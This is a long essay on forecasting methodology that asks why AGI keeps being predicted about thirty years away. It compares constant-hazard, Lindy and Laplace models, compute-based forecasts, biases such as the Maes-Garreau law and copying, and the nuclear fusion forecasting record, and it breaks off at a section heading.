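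Toby Ord explains in *The Lindy Effect* (2023) that a process with a constant hazard rate, such as the decay of a radioactive particle, is memoryless. The expected wait stays the same however long the process has lasted. A forecaster who believes AGI fits this model, with an expected wait of thirty years, will name 2020 in 1990, 2030 in 2000 and 2050 in 2020, and will keep moving the date by one year per year until AGI arrives.

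### How bad is a record of sixty years?

Suppose this forecaster started in 1960. AGI had a 50% chance of not arriving by 1990 and, if it hadn't, a 50% chance of not arriving by 2020, so the chance of still waiting then was 25%.

If the forecaster repeated the forecast every year, the 31 forecasts from 1960 to 1990 all had median dates that passed without AGI. The chance of this was still 25%, because the forecasts were all about the same event. The record looks much worse if they are treated as 31 separate coin tosses, because the chance of losing all of those is about one in two billion.

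So the record is only weak evidence against the forecaster. The rival theory that fits it best is that AGI had no chance of arriving before 2020. Under that theory, a sixty-year wait has a probability of 100%, which is only four times its probability under the thirty-year model. Under a constant hazard rate with a median of 120 years, the probability is 71%, less than three times that of the thirty-year model. The wait would have to last 130 years, until 2090, before its probability under the thirty-year model fell to 5%.

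If AGI hasn't arrived, a forecaster who assumes it has the same chance of arriving each year will have moved the date later. The receding date therefore adds no evidence beyond the absence of AGI.

There is also a selection effect, because the date keeps receding only in histories where AGI has not arrived. Of a hundred imaginary worlds that start in 1960 with this hazard rate, about fifty get AGI by 1990 and another 25 by 2020. By then, only people in the remaining 25 are still forecasting when it will come, and they can look back on sixty years of postponed dates and make Platt's complaint.

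### Why not move the date now?

A natural objection is that the forecaster could see the delay coming. In 2020 they say 2050, but they know that in 2030 they will probably say 2060. It seems they should say 2060 from the start.

To see why they shouldn't, compare what they believe in 2020 about AGI by 2050 with what they expect to believe ten years later.

| What happens by 2030 | Probability, as judged in 2020 | Chance of AGI by 2050, as judged in 2030 |
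|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives | 20.6% | 100% |
| AGI does not arrive | 79.4% | 37.0% |

The weighted average of the two later beliefs is 0.206 + 0.794 × 0.370 = 0.50, the same probability the forecaster gave in 2020. They are nearly 80% sure that their probability will fall to 37%, but it will rise to 100% if AGI arrives in the meantime. Cutting it to 37% in advance would ignore that one-in-five chance.

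The same balance holds if we use the forecaster's average date instead of the median. With this hazard rate the average wait is 1/*h*, or about 43 years, which is longer than the median because a few waits are very long. Each year there is a 97.7% chance that the average date moves one year later and a 2.3% chance that AGI arrives, which brings the date forward by about 43 years. Weighted by their probabilities, these changes cancel out.

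Gregory Lewis (2023) argues in *Rational predictions often update predictably* that rational forecasts in general can be more likely to move one way than the other. He was answering the common view that a rational person's probabilities should be as likely to go up as down. Yudkowsky expressed a version of this view in a Facebook post that Lewis quotes, complaining that other people update slowly in predictable directions, when a sane person's beliefs would be "a random epistemic walk". Lewis replies that today's probability only has to equal the average of tomorrow's possible probabilities. If those possibilities are lopsided, the most likely change can be in a known direction. They usually are lopsided when the question is how long something will take, because waits have a long upper tail.

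Lewis also warns that people who seem to be ahead of the crowd may be overconfident. In his example, the crowd gives each of ten events a 90% chance, and nine of them happen. Someone who gives all ten a 99% chance is closer to the truth nine times but scores worse overall, because the score penalises the one miss so heavily. The same could be true of a sceptic who gave AGI almost no chance in each decade since 1960. By 2020 the sceptic would have beaten the constant-hazard forecaster six times in a row, but there was a 25% chance of that happening even if the thirty-year model were correct.

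The constant-hazard forecaster's beliefs are consistent, but they may still be unreasonable. In 1960, this person would have had to give AGI a 21% chance of arriving by 1970, and the same chance of arriving in the 2020s if it hadn't arrived before then. They would also have had to be so sure of the hazard rate that sixty years of failure didn't lead them to lower it.

### Forecasters who know almost nothing

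A forecaster who is unsure of the hazard rate should give more weight to low rates with each year that passes without AGI, because if the rate were high, AGI would probably have arrived already. Ord calculates that if the forecaster starts by treating every rate from zero up to some maximum as equally likely, then after a long enough wait the median time remaining is about equal to the time already elapsed.

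This is a form of the Lindy effect, in which things that have already lasted a long time tend to last much longer. If we count the absence of AGI from the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, usually taken as the start of AI research, the rule gives a median remaining wait of 30 years in 1986 and 64 years in 2020.

Laplace's rule of succession, an older method, gives almost the same result. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace considered repeated trials with an unknown chance of success and treated all chances from 0 to 1 as equally likely at the start. After *n* failures, his rule gives the next trial a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of success. The chance that the next *m* trials all fail is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1), which is one half when *m* = *n* + 1. If each year is a trial, the median wait is therefore one year longer than under Lindy's rule.

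| Year of forecast | Constant hazard rate | Lindy's rule | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 30 years | 10 years | 11 years |
| 1986 | 30 | 30 | 31 |
| 2006 | 30 | 50 | 51 |
| 2020 | 30 | 64 | 65 |

Neither rule predicts a constant thirty years. Under Lindy's rule the predicted date moves two years later every year, from 2016 for a forecast made in 1986 to 2084 for one made in 2020. The wait is within five years of Platt's thirty only from 1981 to 1991. Real forecasts haven't followed this path lately. According to 80,000 Hours, the median forecast for general AI on Metaculus was fifty years away in 2020, but by February 2026 it was 2033, seven years away. Under Lindy's rule, the wait would have grown from 64 years to 70 over that period.

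Forecasts from Laplace's rule depend on the length chosen for a trial, which shouldn't matter. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, illustrate this defect with earthquakes. If a region has had none for ten years, the rule gives a 67% chance of none in the next ten when a trial is a decade, but 52% when a trial is a year. Under their corrected rule, after *T* years without an event, the chance of at least *t* more years without one is 1/(1 + *t*/*T*). This equals one half when *t* = *T*, as in Lindy's rule.

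For AGI that correction changes the median by only a year. A more serious problem is that Laplace's rule is far too optimistic at the start. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a study for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson (2021) asked what someone should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and since then had heard only how much effort was going into AI and that nobody had built AGI. Using Laplace's rule, this person would have started in 1956 with a 50% chance of AGI arriving in the first year and a 91% chance of it arriving within ten. Anyone who starts out that optimistic will still be too optimistic after 64 years without AGI.

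Davidson therefore replaced the 50% with a much lower first-year chance, based on how long other ambitious technologies took. His central estimate was 1 in 300. After also considering versions that count researchers' work or computation instead of years, he gave AGI about an 8% chance by 2036, compared with 20% under Laplace's rule. Plausible assumptions gave a range of 1% to 18%. Even his high-end estimate for 2100 was 35%, so his median lay beyond the end of the century.

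In the version of his model that counts calendar years, with a first-year chance of 1 in 300, the median distance grew from 299 years in 1956 to 363 in 2020. The forecaster's expectations were so low at the start that 64 years of failure lengthened the wait by only about a fifth. Someone who began with a median of thirty years would have learned much more from the same failure, and their median would have reached 94 years by 2020. To stay at thirty, they would have needed to be nearly certain of the hazard rate from the beginning, or to have some other reason for raising it.

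Ord identifies another way for the distance to settle. If a forecaster is sure that the hazard rate is above some minimum, the Lindy effect eventually fades and the forecast approaches that of a constant hazard rate, though this takes a very long time. If the minimum is 2.3% a year and all higher rates start out equally likely, the distance climbs towards thirty years without ever passing it, and after sixty years of waiting it has reached only about 18.

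### Which clock to use

These rules also depend on what the forecaster counts. If AGI depends on the total work done, then under Lindy's rule the median forecast is the point at which that total doubles. If the total grows by a steady percentage each year, it always takes the same time to double, so the forecast stays the same number of years away. A near-ignorant forecaster could then keep putting AGI thirty years away forever, but only if the total grew by about 2.3% a year.

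AI research has grown much faster than that. When Davidson counted each researcher's year of work as a trial, Laplace's rule gave a 71% chance of AGI by 2036, which at steady growth implies a median about nine years ahead. He didn't trust this figure, because it kept Laplace's even odds on the first trial. But the same rule can give a median of 65 years or nine, depending on whether a trial is a calendar year or a researcher's year of work.

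Scott Alexander (2026), in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, applies Lindy's law to the rapid improvement in AI, which he dates from about 2019. He argues that if we knew nothing about the causes, we should expect the improvement to last about another seven years, with a 22% chance that it ends within two. Applying the same rule in 2026 to the absence of AGI gives another seventy years of waiting. Both forecasts could be right, but they point to very different dates for AGI.

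The physicist Carlton Caves argues in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008) that such a rule is justified only when a process has no recognisable time scale. He was criticising the astrophysicist Richard Gott, who had used the rule to predict how long nations, newspapers and humanity would last. The rule gives any dog a 50% chance of living to twice its present age. In 1999 Caves found six dogs over ten years old and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each that it would not live to twice its age, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour. Gott declined, and Caves would have won all six bets.

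Caves adds that watching a process unfold is usually more informative than knowing its age. AI research has recognisable time scales, such as the rate at which computers improve, and forecasters can watch systems get better. Lindy's and Laplace's rules leave out this evidence. Davidson lists the omission of evidence about how close AGI is as a weakness of his own method. The two rules are better seen as a starting point for someone who hasn't yet looked at the technology.

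### Forecasters who measure progress

Moravec and Cotra did consider the growth in available computation, which makes a receding date harder to defend. Let *R* be the computation that AGI requires and *C* the computation available, both measured in orders of magnitude (powers of ten). If *C* grows by *g* orders of magnitude a year, the forecast distance is (*R* − *C*)/*g* years. When *R* is fixed and *g* is steady, the distance shrinks by a year every year. With *g* steady, it can stay at thirty years only if the estimate of *R* rises as fast as *C*.

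In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the imagined Moravec counts three orders of magnitude as ten years of hardware progress, so *g* is 0.3 and a distance of thirty years is a gap of nine orders of magnitude. To keep that distance constant from 1988 to 2020, a forecaster would have had to raise the estimated requirement by 9.6 orders of magnitude, a factor of about four billion.

Such a large increase is less far-fetched than it sounds, because forecasters can change their assumption about what the computer has to do. The table uses figures from the dialogue, starting with Moravec's estimate that running a brain takes ten trillion operations a second. Training a network of comparable size takes ten trillion rounds of adjustment to 300 trillion parameters, or at least 3 × 10²⁷ operations. Yudkowsky also recalls, only roughly, an estimate from about 2006 that evolution used 10⁴³ operations to produce the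 human brain. The dates assume that the training or evolution must finish within one year and that hardware keeps improving at Moravec's rate.

| What the computer has to do | Operations per second | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Run a brain | 10¹³ | 2010 |
| Train a brain-sized network | 10²⁰ | 2033 |
| Repeat the evolution of the brain | 3 × 10³⁵ | 2085 |

Estimating the compute needed to train a brain, rather than to run one, raises the requirement by seven orders of magnitude, which adds about 23 years to the forecast. That is nearly three-quarters of the increase needed to keep the forecast date equally far away from 1988 to 2020. A forecaster who reached 2010 without AGI and then made this correction would have a new date 23 years away.

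Moving the date back is rational if the forecaster could not have foreseen the correction. Forecasters have to change their estimates when they learn something new, but if they know that their estimates of *R* always turn out too low, they should have raised them already. Yudkowsky's imagined foundation says that Moravec's number was obviously too small because he had ignored training. But in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky denied that the real foundation thought Moravec had been foreseeably silly, and said that in 1990 nobody had enough information to make an estimate like Cotra's. Yudkowsky's own character also thinks the omission looks obvious only to people who grew up with deep learning. Both men therefore treat the compute needed for training as something forecasters had to discover, which makes this correction easier to excuse than a second or third in the same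 direction would be.

Yudkowsky expects better knowledge to have the opposite effect by continuing to lower the true requirement. If the requirement halves every three years, it falls by 0.1 orders of magnitude a year. A forecaster who ignored this decline but kept updating *R* to match current methods would see the date move about four months earlier each year. The date recedes only if corrections like the one for training outweigh this decline.

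A date can also recede without the forecaster correcting a mistake, if they were unsure of *R* from the start. Each year in which the supply grows and AGI doesn't arrive rules out the lowest values of *R*. The psychologists Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) studied a similar problem in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*. When someone searches a limited number of places for something that may not be there, each failure raises the chance that the next place is the right one but lowers the chance of finding it at all.

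Suppose that in 2020 a forecaster gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving within 48 years, spread evenly over those years, because the forecaster expects the supply of computing power to take that long to pass through all the plausible requirements. The median arrival date is 2050. If AGI still hasn't arrived by 2038, the chance that it arrives in the next year has risen from 1.7% to 2.4%, while the chance that it arrives by 2068 has fallen from 80% to 71%. The median has moved to 2059, receding by half a year per year, and is now 21 years away instead of 30.

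Cotra's probabilities (10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100) behave in much the same way. If 2031 came without AGI and nothing else changed, the chance of AGI by 2052 would fall to 44%. The median would move to somewhere between 2057 and 2060, a delay of only five to eight years after eleven years of waiting.

A forecaster of this kind would stay at thirty years only if they thought each tenfold increase in computation was as likely to be enough as the last one, however many had already failed. This is the constant-hazard model again, with computation in place of time. It makes sense for somebody who has no idea how much computation AGI needs, but a model like Cotra's is meant to estimate that amount.

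### How to tell habit from hazard

A list of dates alone can't show whether someone is forecasting rationally. Augenblick and Rabin (2019) prove this for expected values in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*. They show that for any series of expected values, however strange, there is a possible world in which a rational person would be likely to report it. Median dates are even less constrained, because today's median doesn't have to equal the expected value of later medians.

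Probabilities are easier to test. Augenblick and Rabin measure the movement in a person's probability *p* as the sum of its squared changes, and the person's uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*). For a rational person, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. The constant-hazard forecaster passes this test. From 2020 to 2030, the expected movement in their probability of AGI by 2050 is 0.206 × 0.5² + 0.794 × 0.13², or 0.065, and their uncertainty falls by the same amount on average.

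This test works well for detecting people who change their minds too much. When Augenblick and Rabin applied it to over three thousand people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events, beliefs moved about 20% more than they should have. But they show that a single series of very small movements can never prove someone irrational. So if a forecaster pushes the date back by one year every year, that record alone is almost never enough to prove them irrational.

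A better test is to ask forecasters about the near future. Anyone who puts AGI thirty years away because of a constant hazard rate must also give it about an 11% chance within five years and 21% within ten. Someone who says "thirty years" because it sounds reasonable may well call AGI within five years absurd. They could have good reasons for both answers if they expect the hazard rate to rise, but then the time remaining in their forecast should shrink as the years pass.

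If the hazard rate is constant, the 10% date is about 0.15 times as far away as the median date, and the 90% date is about 3.3 times as far away. We can apply this to forecasts that gave more than one probability.

| Forecast | Median distance | Other probability | Distance stated | Distance at a constant hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | 24 years | 10% | 4 years | 3.6 years |
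| Cotra, 2020 | 32 | 10% | 11 | 4.9 |
| Müller and Bostrom's survey, 2012–13 | 27–38 | 90% | about 62 | 90–126 |

Only the 2023 survey comes close to a constant-hazard forecast, and it averaged the curves of many people who disagreed, so it could have that shape even if few of them believed in a constant hazard rate. Compared with the constant-hazard model, Cotra gave AGI much less chance of arriving early, and the experts in 2012 and 2013 gave it much less chance of arriving very late. The model therefore couldn't have justified these forecasters if they had kept postponing their dates by a year every year.

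Another test is to ask forecasters about both an easier and a harder achievement. Someone with real hazard rates in mind should expect the easier one sooner, and someone who answers thirty years to both is probably repeating a favourite number. A forecaster who had a reason for the 2.3% should also be able to say what news would raise or lower it. The forecasters who returned to the question in recent years moved their medians by several years at a time, in both directions. This rules out a fixed hazard rate for most of them, but not every kind of bias.

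The most direct test is calibration, which Lewis recommends. AGI can arrive only once, but people can forecast many technologies. If someone puts a hundred unrelated inventions thirty years away and assumes a constant hazard rate for each, about 21 should arrive within ten years. There is only about a 2% chance that fewer than 13 would. Sempere (2023) planned a similar test of Laplace's rule, using open conjectures in mathematics. He would count how many had been resolved after three, five and ten years, and trust the rule less if the number fell outside its 99% range.

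## What could push forecasters towards thirty years?

A constant hazard rate would justify a constant distance of thirty years, but few real forecasts have the shape it requires. Other explanations concern the forecasters rather than AI. Thirty years may sound moderate to them, or they may hope to live to see AGI. Predicting a date about that far away may help their careers, or they may copy one another. These causes would affect the forecast dates in different ways.

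| Proposed cause | One person's predicted date, as the years pass | Distances across many forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Thirty years sounds moderate | Moves back a year every year | About thirty for everybody, for easy and hard events alike |
| Hope of living to see it | Stays near the person's expected death | Long for the young, short for the old |
| Careers and funding | Moves back when it comes close enough to check | Shortest among people who gain from interest in AI |
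| Copying | Stays put if people copy a year, recedes if they copy "thirty years" | Closer together than independent judgements would be |

### A number that sounds moderate

In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Humbali defends a thirty-year median as the humble choice. His argument uses entropy, a measure of how widely a forecaster spreads their probability. He reasons that someone who expects AGI well before 2050 concentrates their probability in fewer years than the biological anchors report does. He concludes that anyone who might be wrong should spread their probability more widely, which would move their median later.

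Yudkowsky asks whether a median of 50,000 years would be humbler still, since humans have already gone at least that long without building AGI. Humbali agrees that it would have more entropy. But a person with that median would be about 99% sure that AGI won't arrive in the next thousand years, which Humbali admits sounds overconfident. So he settles on a median of thirty years, with the probability spread over the next century, as "about as uncertain as anybody could possibly be". Any other median seems overconfident to him, because it would mean that AGI either probably will or probably won't arrive within thirty years.

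But this reasoning supports any number. A forecaster with a median of ten years is undecided about whether AGI will arrive within ten years, and could call Humbali overconfident because, at a constant hazard rate, his thirty-year median implies a 79% chance that it won't. A forecaster with a median of a century could complain that Humbali gives AGI a 90% chance of arriving within a century. Humbali gets thirty years only because he had already picked that as the period to be undecided about.

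A median alone does not measure uncertainty. Someone who is 80% sure that AGI will arrive between 28 and 32 years from now has a thirty-year median. Someone else with a ten-year median may see a 10% chance that AGI arrives within two years and another 10% chance that it takes more than two centuries. The second person is far less certain, although their median is earlier.

Measuring a forecast's humility by its entropy doesn't favour thirty years either. If a forecaster measures time in years and keeps the shape of the distribution the same, each doubling of the median adds one bit of entropy, so a later median is always humbler. If they measure time in doublings, so that going from 10 to 20 years counts the same as going from 100 to 200, stretching the distribution adds no entropy, and medians of 3, 30 and 300 years are equally humble.

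There is little sign that this bad reasoning is common. Yudkowsky says that Open Philanthropy does not argue like Humbali, and the one real case he mentions is a person who seemed offended that he hadn't moved his dates towards the foundation's. If the reasoning were common, more predictions should cluster around thirty years, but probably fewer than one in five of those recorded fall 25 to 35 years ahead. People who answered with whatever sounded moderate would also have given similar timelines for all tasks and all occupations in the 2023 survey, but the two were almost seventy years apart.

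### Hope of living to see it

A fifty-year-old who expects to die at eighty has thirty years left. If most forecasters are middle-aged, and hoping to live to see AGI influences their predictions, the typical forecast could stay about thirty years ahead for generations. This could happen without anyone postponing their predicted date, because new fifty-year-olds would keep replacing the old ones.

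This idea goes back to Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab. She noticed that some of her male colleagues hoped to escape death by copying their minds into computers, and expected this to become possible shortly before they would die. For a talk in Linz in 1993, she compared published predictions of this kind with the year each predictor would turn seventy. Her colleague Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, later wrote that the years matched for every predictor. But Maes didn't write up the talk or keep the data.

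Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, turned her observation into a law in 2007 and named it after her and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed the same hope about other technologies. Kelly wrote in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, on his blog The Technium, that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the predictor's lifetime. He and a researcher collected predictions of the Singularity and found that about half of the predictors expected it before they died, assuming they lived to 100.

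Kelly's result is much weaker than the one Brooks remembered. Maes reportedly found that the predicted dates fell at the end of the forecasters' lives, while Kelly found only that half of them fell before it. He also assumed a lifespan thirty years longer than she did, so a fifty-year-old could predict any date in the next fifty years and still fit the law.

Armstrong and Sotala tested the stronger claim on their collection of AI predictions. For 55 of them, they could estimate the year the predictor would die and compare it with the predicted date of AI. The two dates were within five years of each other in only 12 cases, or 22%. If the predicted dates were spread evenly over the sixty years around each predictor's expected death, about 17% would be that close by chance. They concluded that the law does not hold for AI.

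AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a second test. If people predicted human-level AI near the end of their own lives, older forecasters would name nearer dates, but in a version of the same data the correlation between age and how far ahead people forecast was only −0.017. This result is less decisive than it looks. If each extra year of age shortened the forecast by a year, ages had a standard deviation of 12 years, and other factors added scatter with a standard deviation of 60 years, the correlation would still be only about −0.2. A sample of about sixty people could easily fail to show it. Armstrong and Sotala's test is better because a few predictions centuries away can't dominate its result.

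Individual cases don't fit well either with the idea that forecasters choose dates they hope to live to see. Turing, at 38, named a date when he would have been 88. Yudkowsky was a teenager when he predicted self-improving AI by 2020, when he would be about forty. He could have named 2060 and still hoped to live to see it.

The law may still be true of other events. AI Impacts points out that mind uploading or a technological singularity might save a person from death fairly directly, while human-level AI would not. That would explain why Maes found the pattern among people who hoped to upload themselves, while Armstrong and Sotala did not find it among people who predicted AI. Kelly also suggests that, apart from any hope, people find it hard to picture the world after their own death, so they place whatever they imagine before it. This would produce the same link with age, so the same evidence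 counts against it.

### Careers and funding

Forecasters may also choose a date because it benefits them. According to a common explanation that Armstrong and Sotala describe, AI always seems to be 15 to 25 years away because that is close enough for researchers to get credit for working on something that will matter, but too far away for anyone to prove them wrong during their careers. In *AI timeline predictions*, Armstrong describes a similar stereotype for any new technology, with a range of 20 to 30 years.

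A forecaster may not even expect to be alive when the date comes. In January 2018 Brooks published a set of technology forecasts in which one possible answer was "Not In My Lifetime", by which he meant after 2049, at least 32 years away. He used it for things he thought would take a long time, and he has graded his forecasts in public as their dates passed. But somebody who wanted to avoid being graded could choose a date just as far away.

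If forecasters choose dates that fall after their careers end, the length of a forecast should depend on how many working years the forecaster has left. A researcher aged 35 needs a forecast of about thirty years to be retired when it fails, while one aged 55 needs only ten. The lack of a correlation with age therefore counts against this explanation too, though only weakly, for the reason already given.

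If career incentives affect forecasts, people who gain from interest in AI should also give nearer dates than people who don't. In Armstrong's recount, AGI researchers and futurists did favour nearer dates than other AI researchers and everyone else. But we would see the same pattern if everybody were sincere, because people who think AGI is near are more likely to work on it or write books about it. Armstrong and Sotala's original finding, that experts and non-experts favour the same distance, depended on the column they misread. Had it held up, it would have been evidence against career incentives, since most journalists have no research funding to protect.

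Predictions of disaster give a rough comparison. The University of Bath's *Oh Dear! Only 20 Years Left* (2024) counts 79 predictions of climate-related doom since 1970, which on average put it twenty years ahead. The people making them weren't trying to build a machine, but many presumably wanted action, and a disaster in twenty years is close enough to alarm an audience. But an average can hide a wide spread, and people might choose twenty years without thinking about what they would gain from it.

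The role of careers and funding is still a conjecture, because nobody seems to have tested it directly. Armstrong and Sotala state the explanation without measuring anyone's incentives. A proper test would ask the same researchers for a date in public and again in an anonymous survey, or compare the dates in their grant applications with the dates they would bet money on.

### Did forecasters copy one another?

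In *Biological Anchors*, Alexander noticed that three prominent forecasts agreed surprisingly well. Metaculus and Cotra's report both gave 2052, and the researchers surveyed in 2016 gave about 2062. He suggested that an optimist would compare them to the 371 known proofs of Pythagoras's theorem, which all reach the same result because any good method leads to the truth. A pessimist would suspect that the forecasters had all adjusted their numbers towards whatever sounded right.

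The agreement calls for some explanation. If three people independently picked dates between 10 and 70 years ahead, with every date equally likely, the chance that all three dates would fall within ten years of one another would be about 7%. The forecasters may have agreed because they knew the same facts. Anyone who thinks computing power matters will look at much the same record of falling prices, and people who reason honestly from the same record can make the same mistake.

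Alexander also noted that the survey came before Cotra's report, so its respondents could not have copied her. The Metaculus forecasters could have, and Cotra could have known about the survey. Alexander's account of his own views shows how easily such forecasts can influence one another. Before reading the report, he based his expectations on Metaculus, the survey and the opinions of a few people he trusted. Cotra's date was close to the average of these, so he saw no need to change his mind. If he had then entered a forecast on Metaculus, the site's combined forecast would have been slightly influenced by the survey and by its own earlier forecast.

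Mixing of this kind makes agreement less informative. If the errors of *n* forecasts have a pairwise correlation of *ρ*, their average is only as good as the average of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent forecasts. With a correlation of 0.5, three forecasts are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to fewer than two.

Copying pulls forecasts together, but the number they converge on depends on where they started, so copying can't explain why that number would be thirty. Humbali, for example, says he moved his estimate towards those of people he spends time with and regards as having slightly higher status, whom he calls "credible". Their estimates lay on both sides of his, so his median hardly changed. The 2016 survey, the earliest of Alexander's three, put the date 45 years ahead. Anyone who copied it would have predicted a date around 2060, and the distance to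 that date would have shrunk as time passed.

Social influence has some direct support, such as Lifland's remark that he moved his date partly because of the people around him. But its effect seems to be limited, since the dates in Ord's 2017 exercise differed by up to 55 years even though the participants had every chance to influence one another beforehand.

To make Ord's exercise a good test, we would also need to show people the other answers, ask again and measure how much they change their own. Another test is to compare the reasons for their forecasts. If people disagree widely about how much computation AGI needs and how fast computation gets cheaper but still agree on the date, they probably adjusted an estimate to reach it.

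A third test is how the forecasts changed when the evidence did. By about 2022, Cotra had brought her median forward by twelve years and the Metaculus crowd had brought its date for weakly general AI forward by about eight, but the researchers surveyed that year had hardly moved. The forecasts no longer agreed, which suggests that the researchers had not been following the forecasters. Cotra and the Metaculus crowd moved together either because they read one another or because both were watching new AI systems more closely than the average researcher was. Most researchers brought their dates forward only after ChatGPT, which fits the second explanation slightly better.

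### The comparison with nuclear fusion

People have told the same joke about nuclear fusion, which would generate electricity by joining light atoms as the sun does, and some real forecasts fit it. Science News' *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn't delivered clean energy* reprints one from February 1968, in which the physicist David J. Rose said that full-scale development could begin within five years. He said fusion might then need another 20 to 30 years to reach the power grid, for a total of 25 to 35 years.

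Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, collected 45 publications from the mid-1980s to 2022 with estimates of how many years away fusion power was. By their estimate, thirty years before the paper the first plant to supply electricity was 19.3 years away, twenty years before it was 28.3, ten years before it was 27.8, and at the time of writing it was 17.8. They concluded that the saying is, "technically speaking", wrong.

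The trend is less clear than these figures suggest. When Takeda and colleagues fitted straight lines, the distance shrank by about 0.25 years per year for a first plant and 0.43 for a commercial one. (Their text swaps these two figures, but their results table is correct.) The predicted dates moved later by about nine and seven months a year, respectively. Neither slope differed significantly from zero, so the data are also consistent with a constant distance. Curves that rise until the 2000s and then fall fitted significantly better.

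Their search also picked up the joke itself, because they looked for phrases such as "always years". When a writer quoted the saying, they counted its number as the writer's own forecast, which happened in about a dozen of the 45 publications. Without those, the median forecast in their list is twenty years ahead for a first plant and about 32 for a commercial one, and individual forecasts range from 8 years to about 80.

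The number in the joke about commercial fusion kept changing, although every version used the word "always" or something like it. It was "25 or 30 years" in 1986, fifty in quotations from 1996 to 2011, forty in 2014 and 2015, and thirty since 2018. So people can agree that a technology has always been the same distance away while misremembering the distance, which is a reason to distrust remarks like Platt's until somebody checks the dates.

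One veteran of the field, writing in Physics Today after sixty years' association with plasma physics, recalled a different pattern, in which the reactor was ten years away when the research programmes were ten years old, twenty when they were twenty, and thirty when they were thirty. This pattern again follows Lindy's rule. It fits Takeda and colleagues' curve for commercial fusion up to 2001, when the distance peaked at 53 years and the research was about fifty years old, but it doesn't fit the fall since then.

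### Forecasts that came with a price

Fusion researchers have a better-documented excuse than most for missed forecasts. In 1976 the US Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) published *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan*, which set out five possible levels of effort, each with its own date for a demonstration reactor. The plan put the total cost at roughly $15 billion in 1978 dollars.

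| Level of effort | Demonstration reactor | Distance from 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Research at an arbitrary level of funding | Perhaps never | – |
| Moderate growth, with new projects waiting for money | Early 21st century | 25 years or more |
| Aggressive | 1998 | 22 years |
| Accelerated | Early to mid-1990s | 15–19 years |
| Maximum effective effort | Around 1990 | 14 years |

ERDA's planners tied their date of 1998 for fusion to a budget, so the missed date alone does not make their forecast a failure. They wrote that others would decide how much money the programme got, and the money for the faster schedules did not come. By the mid-1990s the American target had slipped to about 2025, thirty years away. In 1996 the programme stopped working to a schedule because it could not expect the budget increases the target required.

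The date had moved by 27 years in about twenty years, which is faster than the moving-date version of Platt's law requires. The planners had explained in advance why this might happen. Moravec's dates for AI moved for a similar reason, because nobody paid for the Apollo-scale programme he had imagined.

This doesn't fully clear the fusion forecasters. Nobody tried the maximum effort, so nobody knows whether it would have produced a reactor by 1990. ERDA acknowledged that its dates also depended heavily on how optimistic the planners were about the physics. A researcher can also excuse any missed forecast by saying that more money would have been enough. That excuse is convincing only if the forecaster stated the condition beforehand, as ERDA did, and if the forecast dates get closer when somebody meets it.

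Companies spent far more on computing power after 2020, and most forecasters who returned to the question of human-level AI brought their dates forward. Fusion forecasts also became shorter after about 2010, as large public projects advanced and private companies entered the field, although Takeda and colleagues note that the change began before most of the private money arrived. If people said "thirty years" only out of habit, more money should not have changed the number.

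Two fields can also reach the same number for different reasons. ERDA's main fusion plan called for four large machines, built one after another because engineers were meant to learn from each how to build the next. That takes decades even when everything goes well. AI researchers never had to wait for such a sequence, so a thirty-year forecast for AI needs some other justification.

The comparison also has a selection problem, because people stop telling the thirty-year joke once a technology works, so the examples that come to mind are those that are still late. The writer in Physics Today says people used to tell the same joke about electric rocket propulsion, which hundreds of spacecraft now use.

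### Are forecasts at this distance usually too early?

If people forecasting 20 to 30 years ahead usually err in one direction, we should adjust AGI forecasts at that distance to compensate. Mullins (2018) looked for such errors in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, a study for Open Philanthropy. Mullins extracted 769 forecasts about technology, population, the economy and other subjects from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, established what had happened for 435 of them, and kept 423 after removing outliers. A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast distance, so a thirty-year forecast could be nine years early or late and still succeed.

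| Forecast distance | Forecasts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 47 | 34% |
| 11–20 years | 124 | 34% |
| More than 20 years | 252 | 37% |

Mullins estimated that a random guess would have succeeded 21% of the time. The differences between the three groups were not significant, and the forecasts overall were about as likely to be too early as too late. But a ten-year forecast had to be right to within three years, and a thirty-year forecast only to within nine, so equal success rates do not mean that people predict equally accurately over both periods.

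The finding about early and late errors has a more serious limitation, because Mullins could measure an error in timing only if the event had happened. The analysis included 58 forecasts based on expert opinion, nearly all from a study that the RAND Corporation published in 1964. Only 19 had a date to compare with the prediction, and on average those events happened about six years earlier than the experts expected. That average leaves out the other 39 forecasts. If most of those concerned things that still had not happened after more than fifty years, the experts were usually far too optimistic, rather than too cautious as the average suggests.

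Forecasts of AGI have the same problem in an extreme form. Good's forecast for 2000 and Simon's for 1985 both failed, but no one can measure how far off they were until AGI arrives. A study like this one would leave them out of its average, so Mullins's results can't show whether thirty-year forecasts of AGI tend to be too early.

Forecasts that extended measured trends succeeded 49% of the time and expert opinion only 17%. This difference may not favour a calculation like Cotra's over a survey of researchers, because the two methods were used on different subjects. About half of the trend forecasts came from a United Nations report on urban and rural population, while the RAND experts were mostly guessing when somebody would invent something.

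## Did the report's thirty years come from its model or its author's choices?

Ajeya Cotra's report resembles the forecasts that did best in Mullins's study because it extends trends in the price of computation and in spending on AI. But she could take only some of its numbers from those trends and had to choose the rest. When she announced the draft, she warned that her estimates were "very much in flux" and that many of the inputs weren't "pinned down well".

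### What went into the forecast

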